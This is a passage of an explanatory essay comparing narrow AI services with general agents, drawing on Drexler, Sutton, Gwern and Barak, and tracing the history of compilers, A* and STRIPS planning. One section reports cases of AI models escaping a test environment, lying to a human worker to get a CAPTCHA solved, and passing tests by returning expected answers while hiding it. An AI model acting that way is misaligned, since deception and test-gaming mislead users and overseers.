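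*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, explains why specialised systems lost out to general models in this respect. Its author had understood the 2019 report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as possible, but acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended this. That plan is sensible when training takes little computation, but extremely wasteful when good performance on a set of tasks takes about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can instead do that much training once, for a general model, and then adapt the model to each task with far less computation.

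Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this weakened Drexler's account. One argued that Drexler had described separate modules that people could combine like businesses in an economy, whereas the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models. This critic added that all copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and nearly the same values, so they were much closer to one system than to a society. The essayist replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service with no long-term plans, and that general ability need not make work less modular, just as firms still divide labour among human assistants who can each do many things. The critic expected models to become more agentic, and they have. It is less clear that the copies now act as one agent, since people give them different jobs.

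Another commenter asked who would work out all the uses for AI in a services economy. If a general AI does it, the result looks like central planning by machine. An AI company would have to become enormous to cover ten thousand uses. If every business does it for itself, some will set up their systems to act autonomously, as people were already trying to do with GPT-4. This last case worried the commenter most, because criminals might gain more from such systems than defenders would. The only safeguards against it in Drexler's model are good practice and better security services.

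### Whether capability comes in large lumps

The economist Robin Hanson (2019) raised the problem of concentration in *How lumpy AI services?*, a few weeks after the report appeared. He began with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms. The same could happen to AI services. If a handful of suppliers provided all of them, a large number of services would not mean that power was widely spread.

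One reader of the 2023 essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. His model is therefore compatible with extreme concentration, and the cost of training general models has made concentration much more likely. The essay points out one advantage of this, which is that a small number of developers may be easier to control.

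"Lumpy" can also describe progress over time that comes in a few big advances instead of many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought that AI progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough to reach human level without much warning, and that human-level AI was at least a century away. A century now looks far too long. He was partly right about lumpiness, since general models improved in public over several years. But each improvement raised performance at translation, programming and medical questions together, whereas separate specialist systems would have needed an advance in each field.

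Some evidence from individual problems favours Drexler. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that AI had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected. Chess programs are good evidence that a hard task doesn't always need a general system, but they are much less useful for deciding what to buy for an office with hundreds of different tasks, none of which justifies a research project.

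### Specialists under a general manager

By 2025 Drexler's account of AI services had come to include general models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he wrote that he'd had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become. He now expected generality to become one specialty among others, with a few large models interpreting requests and assigning work, and many smaller ones supplying speed and detailed knowledge.

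Drexler's economic argument starts from the cost of training. The computing power C needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters N times the amount of training data D. Developers usually increase D in proportion to N, so C grows with N². A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing power to train.

| Same training budget | Parameters per model | Total parameters |
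|---|---|---|
| 1 large model | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 100 medium models | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 small models | 5 billion | 50 trillion |

The small models could together hold a hundred times as much information as the large one, and each would be far cheaper to run. But if D falls in proportion to N, the 10,000 small models together use a hundred times as much data as the large one. Unless someone finds that much extra data, the models will train on much of the same material and store much of the same knowledge. Drexler counted only computing costs in this comparison. He said separately that specialisation also requires experts to choose data and check results, and that developers had found it easier to train general models on everything at once. He expected AI assistance to lower these costs and the cost of coordination.

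Drexler's best example is Biomni, which a research group at Stanford built. In Biomni, a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Together they can do far more than any one of them, as Drexler's theory predicts. His evidence that the whole industry was moving this way is much weaker. It is a summary that an AI wrote from another AI's research, and Drexler told readers he hadn't checked it and that they shouldn't cite its details as facts.

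Drexler also noticed a new risk in this arrangement. A model that specialises in orchestration could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. Testing each model's safety separately might therefore reveal nothing alarming.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's latest restatement, puts less weight on narrow components and more on how people organise the work. He treats intelligence as a resource and compares a large AI project to a space programme, in which no single person understands or controls everything. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and people choose among them with help from other systems that look for problems. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, while monitors report what goes wrong and people revise the plan.

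Drexler argues that a set of AI services would work even if every component were superintelligent. A system whose task is to finish an assignment on time and within budget has no use for unlimited money or for its own survival. Collusion between systems would be difficult because they would have opposing jobs, such as proposing plans and criticizing those plans. Drexler accepts that a system with persistent, unlimited goals would probably try to gain resources and avoid being shut down. But he claims that high capability doesn't require such goals, so people can choose to build systems without them.

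Drexler's proposal is much more specific about who does what than the slogan that intelligence is a resource. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says his work deeply rejects the habit of picturing AI in human terms, but admits that it can be frustrating to read. In the guide's discussion on LessWrong, one reader complained that another summary of Drexler's ideas was mostly vague metaphors that explained no mechanism. The complaint is strongest where Drexler relies on structure to make unreliable components trustworthy. Two models with opposing jobs may still make the same mistake if they learned from the same data, and people may approve plans without reading them. The framework also doesn't answer whether connected systems would stay within their assigned tasks, which is partly an experimental question.

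### How the 2019 forecast has held up

Drexler's account of research automation has held up best. Language models now produce training data for other models and grade their answers. NovelSeek, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, develops training methods and network designs for particular scientific tasks. In these cases one system works on another, and developers can still freeze a model before releasing it. The intelligence explosion Good described may or may not follow, but the early stages look more like Drexler's description than like a single machine rewriting itself.

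Drexler wrongly expected separate services to run on separate systems. He listed translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking as services that "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems, but one general model can now translate, prove theorems and find security flaws. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Within four years, people were using ChatGPT for questions on nearly any subject.

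Drexler expected that superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" exist before superintelligent agents, so that people would have excellent advice and strong security when dangerous agents appeared. Developers have instead turned general models into agents while the methods for overseeing them are still unreliable. This doesn't strictly refute Drexler, because he was writing about superintelligent agents, but people can't count on having that protection before dangerous agents appear.

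Drexler predicted that leaders would keep strategic control. That prediction will not be seriously tested until leaders regularly do worse by overruling an AI's advice than by following it.

Several other claims are too loose to check. A forecast that something "will or readily could" happen fits almost any outcome, because it also covers things that could have happened but didn't. Drexler also thought it safe to say that complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which rules out only the two extremes. Comprehensive services include every useful ability by definition, so no agent could offer a service beyond them. In the latest restatement, Drexler avoids the problem by making no forecast. He presents it as an account of what people could choose to build, so it can show that a safer arrangement is possible but not that anyone will adopt it.

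In the 2019 report, Drexler predicted that somebody would probably go beyond services and build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because many people wanted to and advanced services would make it easier.

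## The case that general agents displace narrow tools

Drexler expected people to build general agents because many of them wanted to. Some critics of narrow AI make a stronger claim, that people who rely on narrow tools will lose to competitors who don't. Two arguments support this claim, and people often treat them as one. The argument for generality is that broad methods with a lot of computing power overtake systems built on expert knowledge of one task. The argument for agency is that systems that act do better than systems that only advise. Either could be right without the other, since both narrow and general systems can be built to act or only to advise.

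### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for generality is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had won "by a large margin", and he attributed this to the falling cost of computation. He argued that researchers plan projects as if their computing power will stay about the same, so they try to improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and someone with a simpler method and far more computation overtakes them.

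Sutton's clearest case is chess. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Similarly, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that methods for training language models that perform better with a little computing power can perform worse with a lot.

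Sutton's examples concern methods, and most of the winning systems were narrow. The system that beat Kasparov could only play chess. DeepMind later used one learning method on many Atari video games, but training a system on one game usually made it worse at learning another, so the company trained a separate system for each game. Sutton's history is therefore evidence against building in expertise by hand, but it gives no reason to expect that one system will do every job.

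Nick Bostrom gave a commercial reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. The economy contains so many different tasks that nobody could write special-purpose software for all of them, and some would change before the software was ready. A system that can learn new tasks by itself avoids this problem. Language models added a second reason, because training on ordinary text teaches them thousands of subjects at once, including many the developer never had in mind.

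The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved to a different part of the system. Image-labelling networks, for example, work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Having a network learn this instead would take many times more computation. Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red. Engineers could add more training images, but somebody has to collect and label them, and Brooks counted that as building in knowledge too.

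He wanted researchers to compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity and electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He also warned that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks and called this unsustainable, but progress has continued so far.

Brooks was right that people still design these systems, but their effort has increasingly gone into designs that can be reused across many tasks, which favours general systems. A network that recognises objects anywhere in a picture can detect both road signs and tumours, whereas a rule about pawn structure is useful only in chess.

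Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such a system could start from a language model. Sutton accepted that this was possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become stuck there. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A system can learn this way only if it acts and sees what happens, so Sutton's version of the argument for generality also leads to agents.

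### People as the slowest step

Gwern makes an economic argument for agency and another about intelligence. The economic argument starts from what customers want. Investors want profits rather than excellent advice about a share price that will change in microseconds, and travellers want to arrive rather than read directions. A tool leaves customers with work to do, and they may be slow at it.

Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, to show how much this matters. Saylor Academy's *Parallelism and Performance* gives the law for a program that runs partly on several processors, but it applies to any job with a fixed series of steps. If a fraction p of the job's time can be made n times faster, and the rest can't be made faster at all, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

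S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a person's review takes 20% of the time a job needs, so p is 0.8. Even if a machine does everything else instantly, the job still takes a fifth of its original time, so it can go at most five times as fast.

| Speed-up of everything except review | Speed-up of the whole job | Review's share of the remaining time | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
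| None | 1 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 96% | 26 times |
| Instant | 5 | 100% | Unlimited |

The last column shows Gwern's main point. A firm gains little by removing the reviewer when the machine is slow. But once the machine is a hundred times faster, the reviewer causes almost all of the delay, and the firm might even accept a somewhat worse system that doesn't need one.

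Firms have ways around this limit. They can hire more reviewers, or let the system start the next job while the last one waits for approval. They can also check one job in ten, or a whole day's work at once, but then the system acts with less approval and becomes more of an agent. Human review also matters less to speed when the work is slow for other reasons. If a program proposes a new drug, an afternoon's review by a doctor adds almost nothing to a trial that takes years. The pressure to remove people is strongest where the rest of the process is fast, as in trading.

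Reviewers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare opening moves. Chess games have clear results, so it is easy to tell when the person has become the weaker partner. An office may have no comparable test, so it could keep useless reviewers for years or remove useful ones too early.

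YouTube used to recommend videos with a system that predicted which one a user would watch next. It replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Both systems only recommended videos, so the example supports the argument for agency but not the argument for generality.

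### Whether acting makes a system smarter

In the other half of the essay, Gwern argues that agents would also be more intelligent than tools, not just faster to use, because a system learns better if it can choose what to compute, which data to study and which experiments to run.

A program that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a factory rejects parts above some unknown weight between 0 and 1 kilogram, and a program has to find the limit to the nearest gram by asking whether particular parts would pass. With parts of random weights, it needs roughly 1,000 answers. If it can choose each part, it asks about the middle of the remaining range, halves the range each time, and needs only 10 answers, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, the number of answers needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε). Few real problems are this simple, but Gwern cites similar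 gains in the design of medical trials and other experiments.

Some things are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of data. A recording of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program trained on it would never see one. To learn to grip, the program has to try, see how close it came and try again. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Go programs trained only on human games also have trouble with strategies so bad that no person would use them. A tool trained on routine cases can fail in the same way when something unusual happens, so its lack of agency doesn't make it reliable.

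Gwern uses "agent" very broadly here, to include a network that selects which words of a sentence to focus on and a program that picks its own training examples. The program in the factory example follows a one-line rule, and nobody worries that it will take control.

Most of the choices that Gwern lists also happen during training, before the developer freezes the system and sells it. A Go program that learned by playing millions of games can just show a player the best move. If Gwern is right, developers need systems that act while they learn, at least in simulations, but the finished product can still be a tool. That would change if Sutton is right that the best systems will keep learning from experience while people use them, because such systems would have to keep acting.

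### The proof that agents can do whatever tools do

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except report information, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Let T be the set of strategies that only report, and A the set of all strategies, including those that act. If V(s) is the value of strategy s, then because A contains everything in T,

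max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T.

The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, and better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and to operate long enough to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

The mathematics is correct, but it describes the best strategy an agent could follow, which may not be the one it learned in training. The agent a buyer gets may send the wrong payment even when it could have done nothing.

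The proof also assumes that a strategy has the same value whichever system follows it. A bank might use one program to recommend payments and another that can also send them. In a month when the second program only makes recommendations, both do the same thing, but the bank still has to spend money restricting the second program's access, monitoring it and deciding who would be liable for a mistake. Sometimes a buyer will pay for a guarantee that the system can't act at all.

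Whether a firm should keep human reviewers often depends on how much errors cost. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $1,000. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a review prevents $8 in losses on average, so the firm should keep its reviewers. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, a review prevents only $4 in losses, and the firm saves money by stopping. But if a mistake costs $100,000, reviews remain worthwhile until the system makes fewer than one mistake in 16,000 tasks. Better systems therefore replace people in low-stakes work first, and may not replace them in high-stakes work for a long time.

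Gwern accepts that regulation, and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together, could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". High-speed trading shows how strong that pressure can be. Trading programs can lose money faster than staff can work out what has gone wrong, as happened at Knight Capital. Gwern argues that trading firms still can't involve many people in the process, because a slower firm wouldn't be profitable.

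### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested that a language model trained to predict text could supply intelligence to a person or an AI agent, much as a forklift with no plans of its own lets its driver lift more than the strongest athlete. In reply to a question about Gwern's essay, he wrote that developers had used 99.9% of the computation for models like GPT-3.5 on predicting text, and that a light "adapter" turned the predictor into a chatbot. He thought this division was necessary because a model can take trillions of training steps on existing text but can't take trillions of actions and wait for the result of each. Tools and agents would then specialise rather than compete, with the predictor supplying most of the intelligence for whatever agent ran on top of it.

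Barak answered only the half of Gwern's case about intelligence. He expected useful agents, and he didn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. His forklift is also a general model, so even if he was right, his argument doesn't support narrow systems. He concluded that if many agents can use the same predictor, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though he added that such a world might not be safer.

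The 99.9% figure is now out of date. Since 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning, mostly on problems such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 models all used the same underlying predictor, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", meaning on the scale of the original training on text. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, reported that later training had taken more computation than training the original predictor. Two major versions later, *Introducing Composer 2.5* put later training's share of the computation at 85%, although that includes some further training besides reinforcement learning.

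This is awkward for Barak, because he had argued that intelligence grows with the amount of computation. By that measure, some models now get a large part of their intelligence from practicing tasks.

His picture looks much better when measured by information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared text prediction with reinforcement learning. When a model predicts text, each token (a word or part of a word) gives it up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. When it practises a long task through reinforcement learning and learns only whether it succeeded, it gets at most one bit for the whole attempt, which may run to a million tokens. Ord noted that these are upper limits, and that one bit about success can be worth more than many bits about the wording of a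 careless internet comment. Epoch AI, a research group, replied to his wider argument that data on reinforcement learning are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved.

A chess experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to a billion parameters to predict moves in human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, the better it solved puzzles afterward. But as total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also grew, rising from 5% to 32% for one small model. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that the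 model had almost never chosen, although it also reinforced some wrong ones.

The experiment used small models playing a game with exact answers, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It still supports a weaker version of Barak's view, in which agents depend heavily on a good predictor but also learn important things by acting.

Ord suspects that the shift from predicting text to reinforcement learning will make models less general. Predicting text taught them about everything people write about, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that developers choose to train. If Ord is right, the arguments for generality and for agency conflict, because the training that makes a model a better agent would produce fewer unplanned abilities. Developers would have to pay to train more skills one at a time, as the makers of narrow systems do.

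### Whether effective systems become agents anyway

In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers may get agents whether or not they want them, because AI systems become more driven as they are trained to be more effective. Soares heads the institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, and training strengthens whatever succeeds. On long, difficult tasks, what succeeds often includes persisting, getting around obstacles and finding methods that nobody suggested.

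They give several examples. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did two things Anthropic had not asked for. Anthropic found that it sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this from them.

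The examples show that developers can't make a model behave like a tool just by telling it to. They are weaker evidence that such models have lasting goals of their own, because in each case the model was trying to finish a task someone had given it. Drexler would classify these cases as misbehavior by a bounded service.

The claim also depends on the kind of task. A better route finder will only find better routes, and a better version of Drexler's translator will only translate more accurately, because initiative doesn't help with either task. It does help with software projects that take days, and developers are training their models on such projects because customers will pay for the results. They then sell the same models as chatbots. A customer who wants only advice may therefore get a model whose habits come partly from training as an agent, unless a system trained just to give advice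 is good enough to buy instead.

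## How compilers, planning and knowledge graphs stopped being called AI

People have relied for decades on narrow systems for work that once seemed to need human intelligence. Compilers turn programs that people can read into instructions that computers can run, route finders plan journeys, and search engines look up facts to show beside their results. Few users think of these as AI. People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works and they understand it, a habit known as the AI effect. This appeals to anyone who thinks general intelligence is a collection of bounded techniques, because it suggests that AI's successes were narrow systems all along.

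Compilers shared some of AI's ambitions but were hardly ever called AI. Planning is still a field of AI research, although many of its products are no longer called AI. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things, developed about as much from databases as from AI.

### FORTRAN and its doubters

In the early 1950s, almost all programmers wrote in machine language, the coded instructions that a computer's circuits carry out, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. Memory was tiny, and many machines had no circuits for arithmetic with fractions, so writing an efficient program took a lot of ingenuity. John Backus led the IBM team that developed FORTRAN, the first widely used language that let people write programs in something like ordinary algebra. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), Backus recalled that programmers saw their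 work as a creative art that required human inventiveness.

They had some evidence for this. Several groups had already built "automatic programming" systems, which accepted a more convenient notation and did some of the detailed work, but these made the computer run five to ten times more slowly. Backus remembered promoters claiming that the systems had "almost human abilities" to understand what a user needed, when in fact they did clerical work and were hard to use.

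In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus compared the programmers of the time to a priesthood that guarded its mysteries from ordinary people. His main example was their neglect of a system that Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. It was the first working compiler for algebraic formulas, yet hardly anyone wrote about it for years. Backus called his own impressions "definitely biased", and his memory was fallible. He long believed he got the idea of using algebra from a demonstration of the MIT system, until he saw a 1954 letter showing that his team had started first.

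Backus built FORTRAN to reduce the cost of programming. A computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent equal amounts on programmers and machines, between five-eighths and three-quarters of its money went on writing and debugging programs. That share would grow as computers became cheaper.

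IBM's next computer, the 704, made the job harder. Clumsy programs from earlier automatic systems had made little difference to speed, because the computer spent most of its time simulating arithmetic with fractions. The 704 did that arithmetic in its circuits, about ten times faster, so wasted steps would now be obvious. Backus thought customers would probably reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. When his team described the plan to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most didn't believe FORTRAN could produce efficient programs.

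The FORTRAN team expected to finish the compiler in about six months but took until April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The IBM 704 compiled it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong answers, but the programmer found the mistake, corrected one statement and reran the program successfully. He thought writing it by hand might have taken three days, plus the time to correct it.

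The team admitted that one job they had picked was a poor test. Better evidence came a year later. By late 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use. Careful records from one company that wrote programs under contract showed that a working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as without it.

### From a formula to machine instructions

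A single line of FORTRAN shows what a compiler does. The line

A = B*C + D

tells the computer to multiply B by C, add D, and store the result as A. The 704 couldn't carry out a whole formula, only one small step at a time, so the compiler had to work out which steps to use and in what order.

FORTRAN's compiler gave each operation a level, following the usual rule that multiplication comes before addition. It then broke the formula into smaller definitions, using new names for the intermediate results:

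u₀ = u₁ + D

u₁ = B × C

Reading these from the bottom up gives the right order. A simple compiler would translate each definition separately, using six instructions to calculate u₁, save it in memory, fetch it back and add D. FORTRAN's compiler could detect that u₁ was already in the accumulator, the part of the 704 that held the last result, so it left out the saving and fetching and used four instructions. If B is 2, C is 3 and D is 4, these four instructions work as follows.

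| Instruction | What the 704 does | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LDQ B | Copies B into a second register, ready to multiply | Not yet used |
| FMP C | Multiplies by C | 6 |
| FAD D | Adds D | 10 |
| STO A | Stores the result as A | 10 |

Doing this efficiently across a whole program was much harder, particularly for loops, which repeat the same steps on every item in a list. The 704 had three registers for keeping track of positions in lists, and a program could easily need more. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited registers of this kind. It then simulated running that program many times, choosing at random at each fork, to estimate how often each part would run. Finally, it assigned the three real registers to minimize wasted time in the parts that ran most often.

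Backus recalled that the team that wrote the compiler was "often astonished" when it made a program more efficient in ways they wouldn't have thought of themselves. No other compiler matched its handling of loops until the middle or late 1960s.

This is good evidence that work that looks creative can consist of bounded techniques. The team replaced programmers' private tricks with a large number of cases that a machine could check one by one. But the compiler took over only one part of programming. People still had to decide what the program should do and express it exactly. The team badly underestimated how hard that was, writing in 1954 that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate" writing code and correcting it.

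### Whether compilers were ever called AI

Programmers often compare early compilers with the language models that write code today, as Haldar does on a personal blog. The comparison is fair because in both cases programmers doubted that a machine could do their work. It is mostly wrong, though, to list compilers among the things that used to be AI, as some people do. Work on FORTRAN began in 1954, before McCarthy and his co-authors coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the team called its product an automatic coding system.

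Compilers came closest to being called AI in November 1958, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory held a symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes". According to TIME's *Machines with Experience*, the purpose was to raise computers above the rank of "half-witted prodigies". The laboratory's proceedings (1959) include a group of papers on automatic programming, including one by Backus and another by Grace Hopper. Hopper had described automatic coding as one of the answers to "a programmer's prayer" in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955). The same volume as the 1958 symposium papers includes Minsky on methods of artificial intelligence and McCarthy on programs with common sense.

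At the symposium, Backus (1958) described automatic programming as a special topic within the study of mechanised thought, and expected each to help the other. In his paper, *Automatic Programming*, he defined "thinking" as any processing of information that leads to behaviour people would call thinking in a person. By that definition, he wrote, devising an efficient program "may be taken to require thinking".

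Compilers were already helping AI researchers. McCarthy was using FORTRAN for a chess program, and two IBM researchers were using it for a program that proved geometry theorems. Backus expected the geometry program to take 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements, which would compile to about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the researchers told him that writing such programs by hand would be virtually impossible.

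In 1958, the leading compiler writer was willing to count his work as a step towards thinking machines. But the symposium put automatic programming under its own heading, and in the first volume's contents the words "artificial intelligence" appear only in the title of Minsky's paper. Compilers are relevant to what machines can do because they automated something that people had thought needed a human mind, but they are a poor example of a field losing its name because they were never a branch of AI.

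Later, compiler writers sometimes borrowed from AI. Fraser's *A Knowledge-Based Code Generator Generator* described a program that read a description of a computer and produced part of a compiler for it. The program used rules that captured what experts knew about computers and programming languages, a typical AI method at the time.

### Where the name "automatic programming" went

Compiling used to be called automatic programming. In a 1959 symposium, the computer scientist Alan Perlis defined automatic programming as turning languages suited to people's problems into machine code (Perlis, *Symposium on automatic programming*). In 1954, "compiler" could instead mean a program that combined existing routines, and Laning and Zierler called their compiler a "system".

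According to Rich and Waters in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992), nobody by then used "automatic programming" for compilers any more. They described the term as a moving target that shifted as people came to expect more. The University of Texas at Austin's course page *Automatic Programming* similarly explains that "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice".

The new target was program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should achieve, and this work stayed within AI. The research classification scheme of ACM (1998), the largest professional society for computing, lists compilers under programming languages, next to debuggers and interpreters, but lists automatic programming, including program synthesis, under artificial intelligence.

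Rich and Waters thought that the popular idea of automatic programming combined three features that no system could yet offer together: taking requests directly from ordinary users, working equally well in every field, and needing no human help. But a short request only makes sense to someone who knows the field. A manager who asks for "a new accounting system" leaves out almost everything, and an accountant has to fill in the gaps. A program that took short requests in every field would therefore have to be an expert in every field.

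They gave a cash machine as an example of how much a request leaves out. It is easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount, but that description omits how the bank protects the passwords, how quickly the machine must respond, and what should happen if the line to the bank fails halfway through a withdrawal. No description can cover everything, so the system has to make sensible assumptions and explain them.

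Researchers responded by giving up one of the three features. Some designed more powerful languages for professional programmers. Others built generators that took requests from ordinary users and needed no help, but worked in only one narrow field. Rich and Waters worked on an assistant that left the programmer in charge.

Rich and Waters wrote that there was "no hint" of AI approaching expertise in every field. General language models now have much of the missing knowledge and can write programs from short requests in many fields. People still have to check and revise the results, as Rich and Waters expected. But much of what automatic programming needed turned out to be broad knowledge, which the narrow generators could not supply.

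### Shakey and the shortest route

Planning fits the AI effect better, because much of it began in an AI laboratory. From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, built a wheeled robot called Shakey. It had a camera and could move between rooms and push boxes. A large computer elsewhere in the building did most of the calculation. Shakey had to find paths around obstacles and work out which actions to take in which order.

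For finding paths, Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the institute published a method called A* (pronounced "A star") in 1968. It builds many partial routes and always extends the one that looks most promising. It gives each partial route, ending at some point n, a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance covered so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate is the "heuristic", and for road journeys it can be the straight-line distance to the destination.

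Suppose one partial route has covered 4 km and ends 10 km in a straight line from the destination, while another has covered 6 km and ends 5 km away. Their scores are 14 and 11, so A* extends the second route first, even though it is longer so far. If that route then runs into a detour that pushes its score above 14, A* returns to the first.

A* always finds the shortest route if its estimates of the remaining distance are never too high. The score of an unfinished route is then never more than its true total length, so once a complete route has the lowest score, no unfinished route can turn out to be shorter. Straight-line distance is a safe estimate because no road can be shorter than a straight line.

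A* was an AI result built on work from outside AI. Gutierrez (2021), in *Knowledge Graphs*, describes A* as a generalisation of an algorithm that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm if every estimate of the remaining distance is zero. It still finds the shortest route, but it searches in all directions equally. Dijkstra devised the algorithm to demonstrate a new computer and had no interest in imitating thought.

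### A truck and a package

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a system for choosing actions, in 1971. It describes the world as a list of facts, and each action by the facts that must be true beforehand (its preconditions), the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. A delivery problem with one truck and one package needs three kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
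|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Truck is at X | Truck is at Y | Truck is at X |
| Load at X | Truck is at X; package is at X | Package is in truck | Package is at X |
| Unload at X | Truck is at X; package is in truck | Package is at X | Package is in truck |

Anything not mentioned in an action's description stays as it was. Earlier programs that reasoned in formal logic needed a separate statement that driving a truck doesn't change the colour of the package, and similar statements for every other fact and action.

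Suppose the truck starts at a depot, the package is at a warehouse, and the goal is to have the package at a shop. The truck can't load the package at the start because they are in different places. The shortest plan has four steps.

| Step | Truck | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Depot | Warehouse |
| Drive from depot to warehouse | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| Load at warehouse | Warehouse | In truck |
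| Drive from warehouse to shop | Shop | In truck |
| Unload at shop | Shop | Shop |

This example has only 12 possible situations, since the truck can be in three places and the package can be in any of those or in the truck. A computer could check them all. With ten places and ten packages, there are 10 × 11¹⁰ situations, or about 259 billion, so a planner needs a way to avoid checking most of them.

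STRIPS did this by looking for actions that would remove a difference between the current situation and the goal. Many later planners instead use heuristic search, as A* does. They have no map on which to measure a straight line, so they get their estimate by solving an easier version of the problem. In one common version, actions never delete facts, so a truck that drives from the depot to the warehouse is in both places at once.

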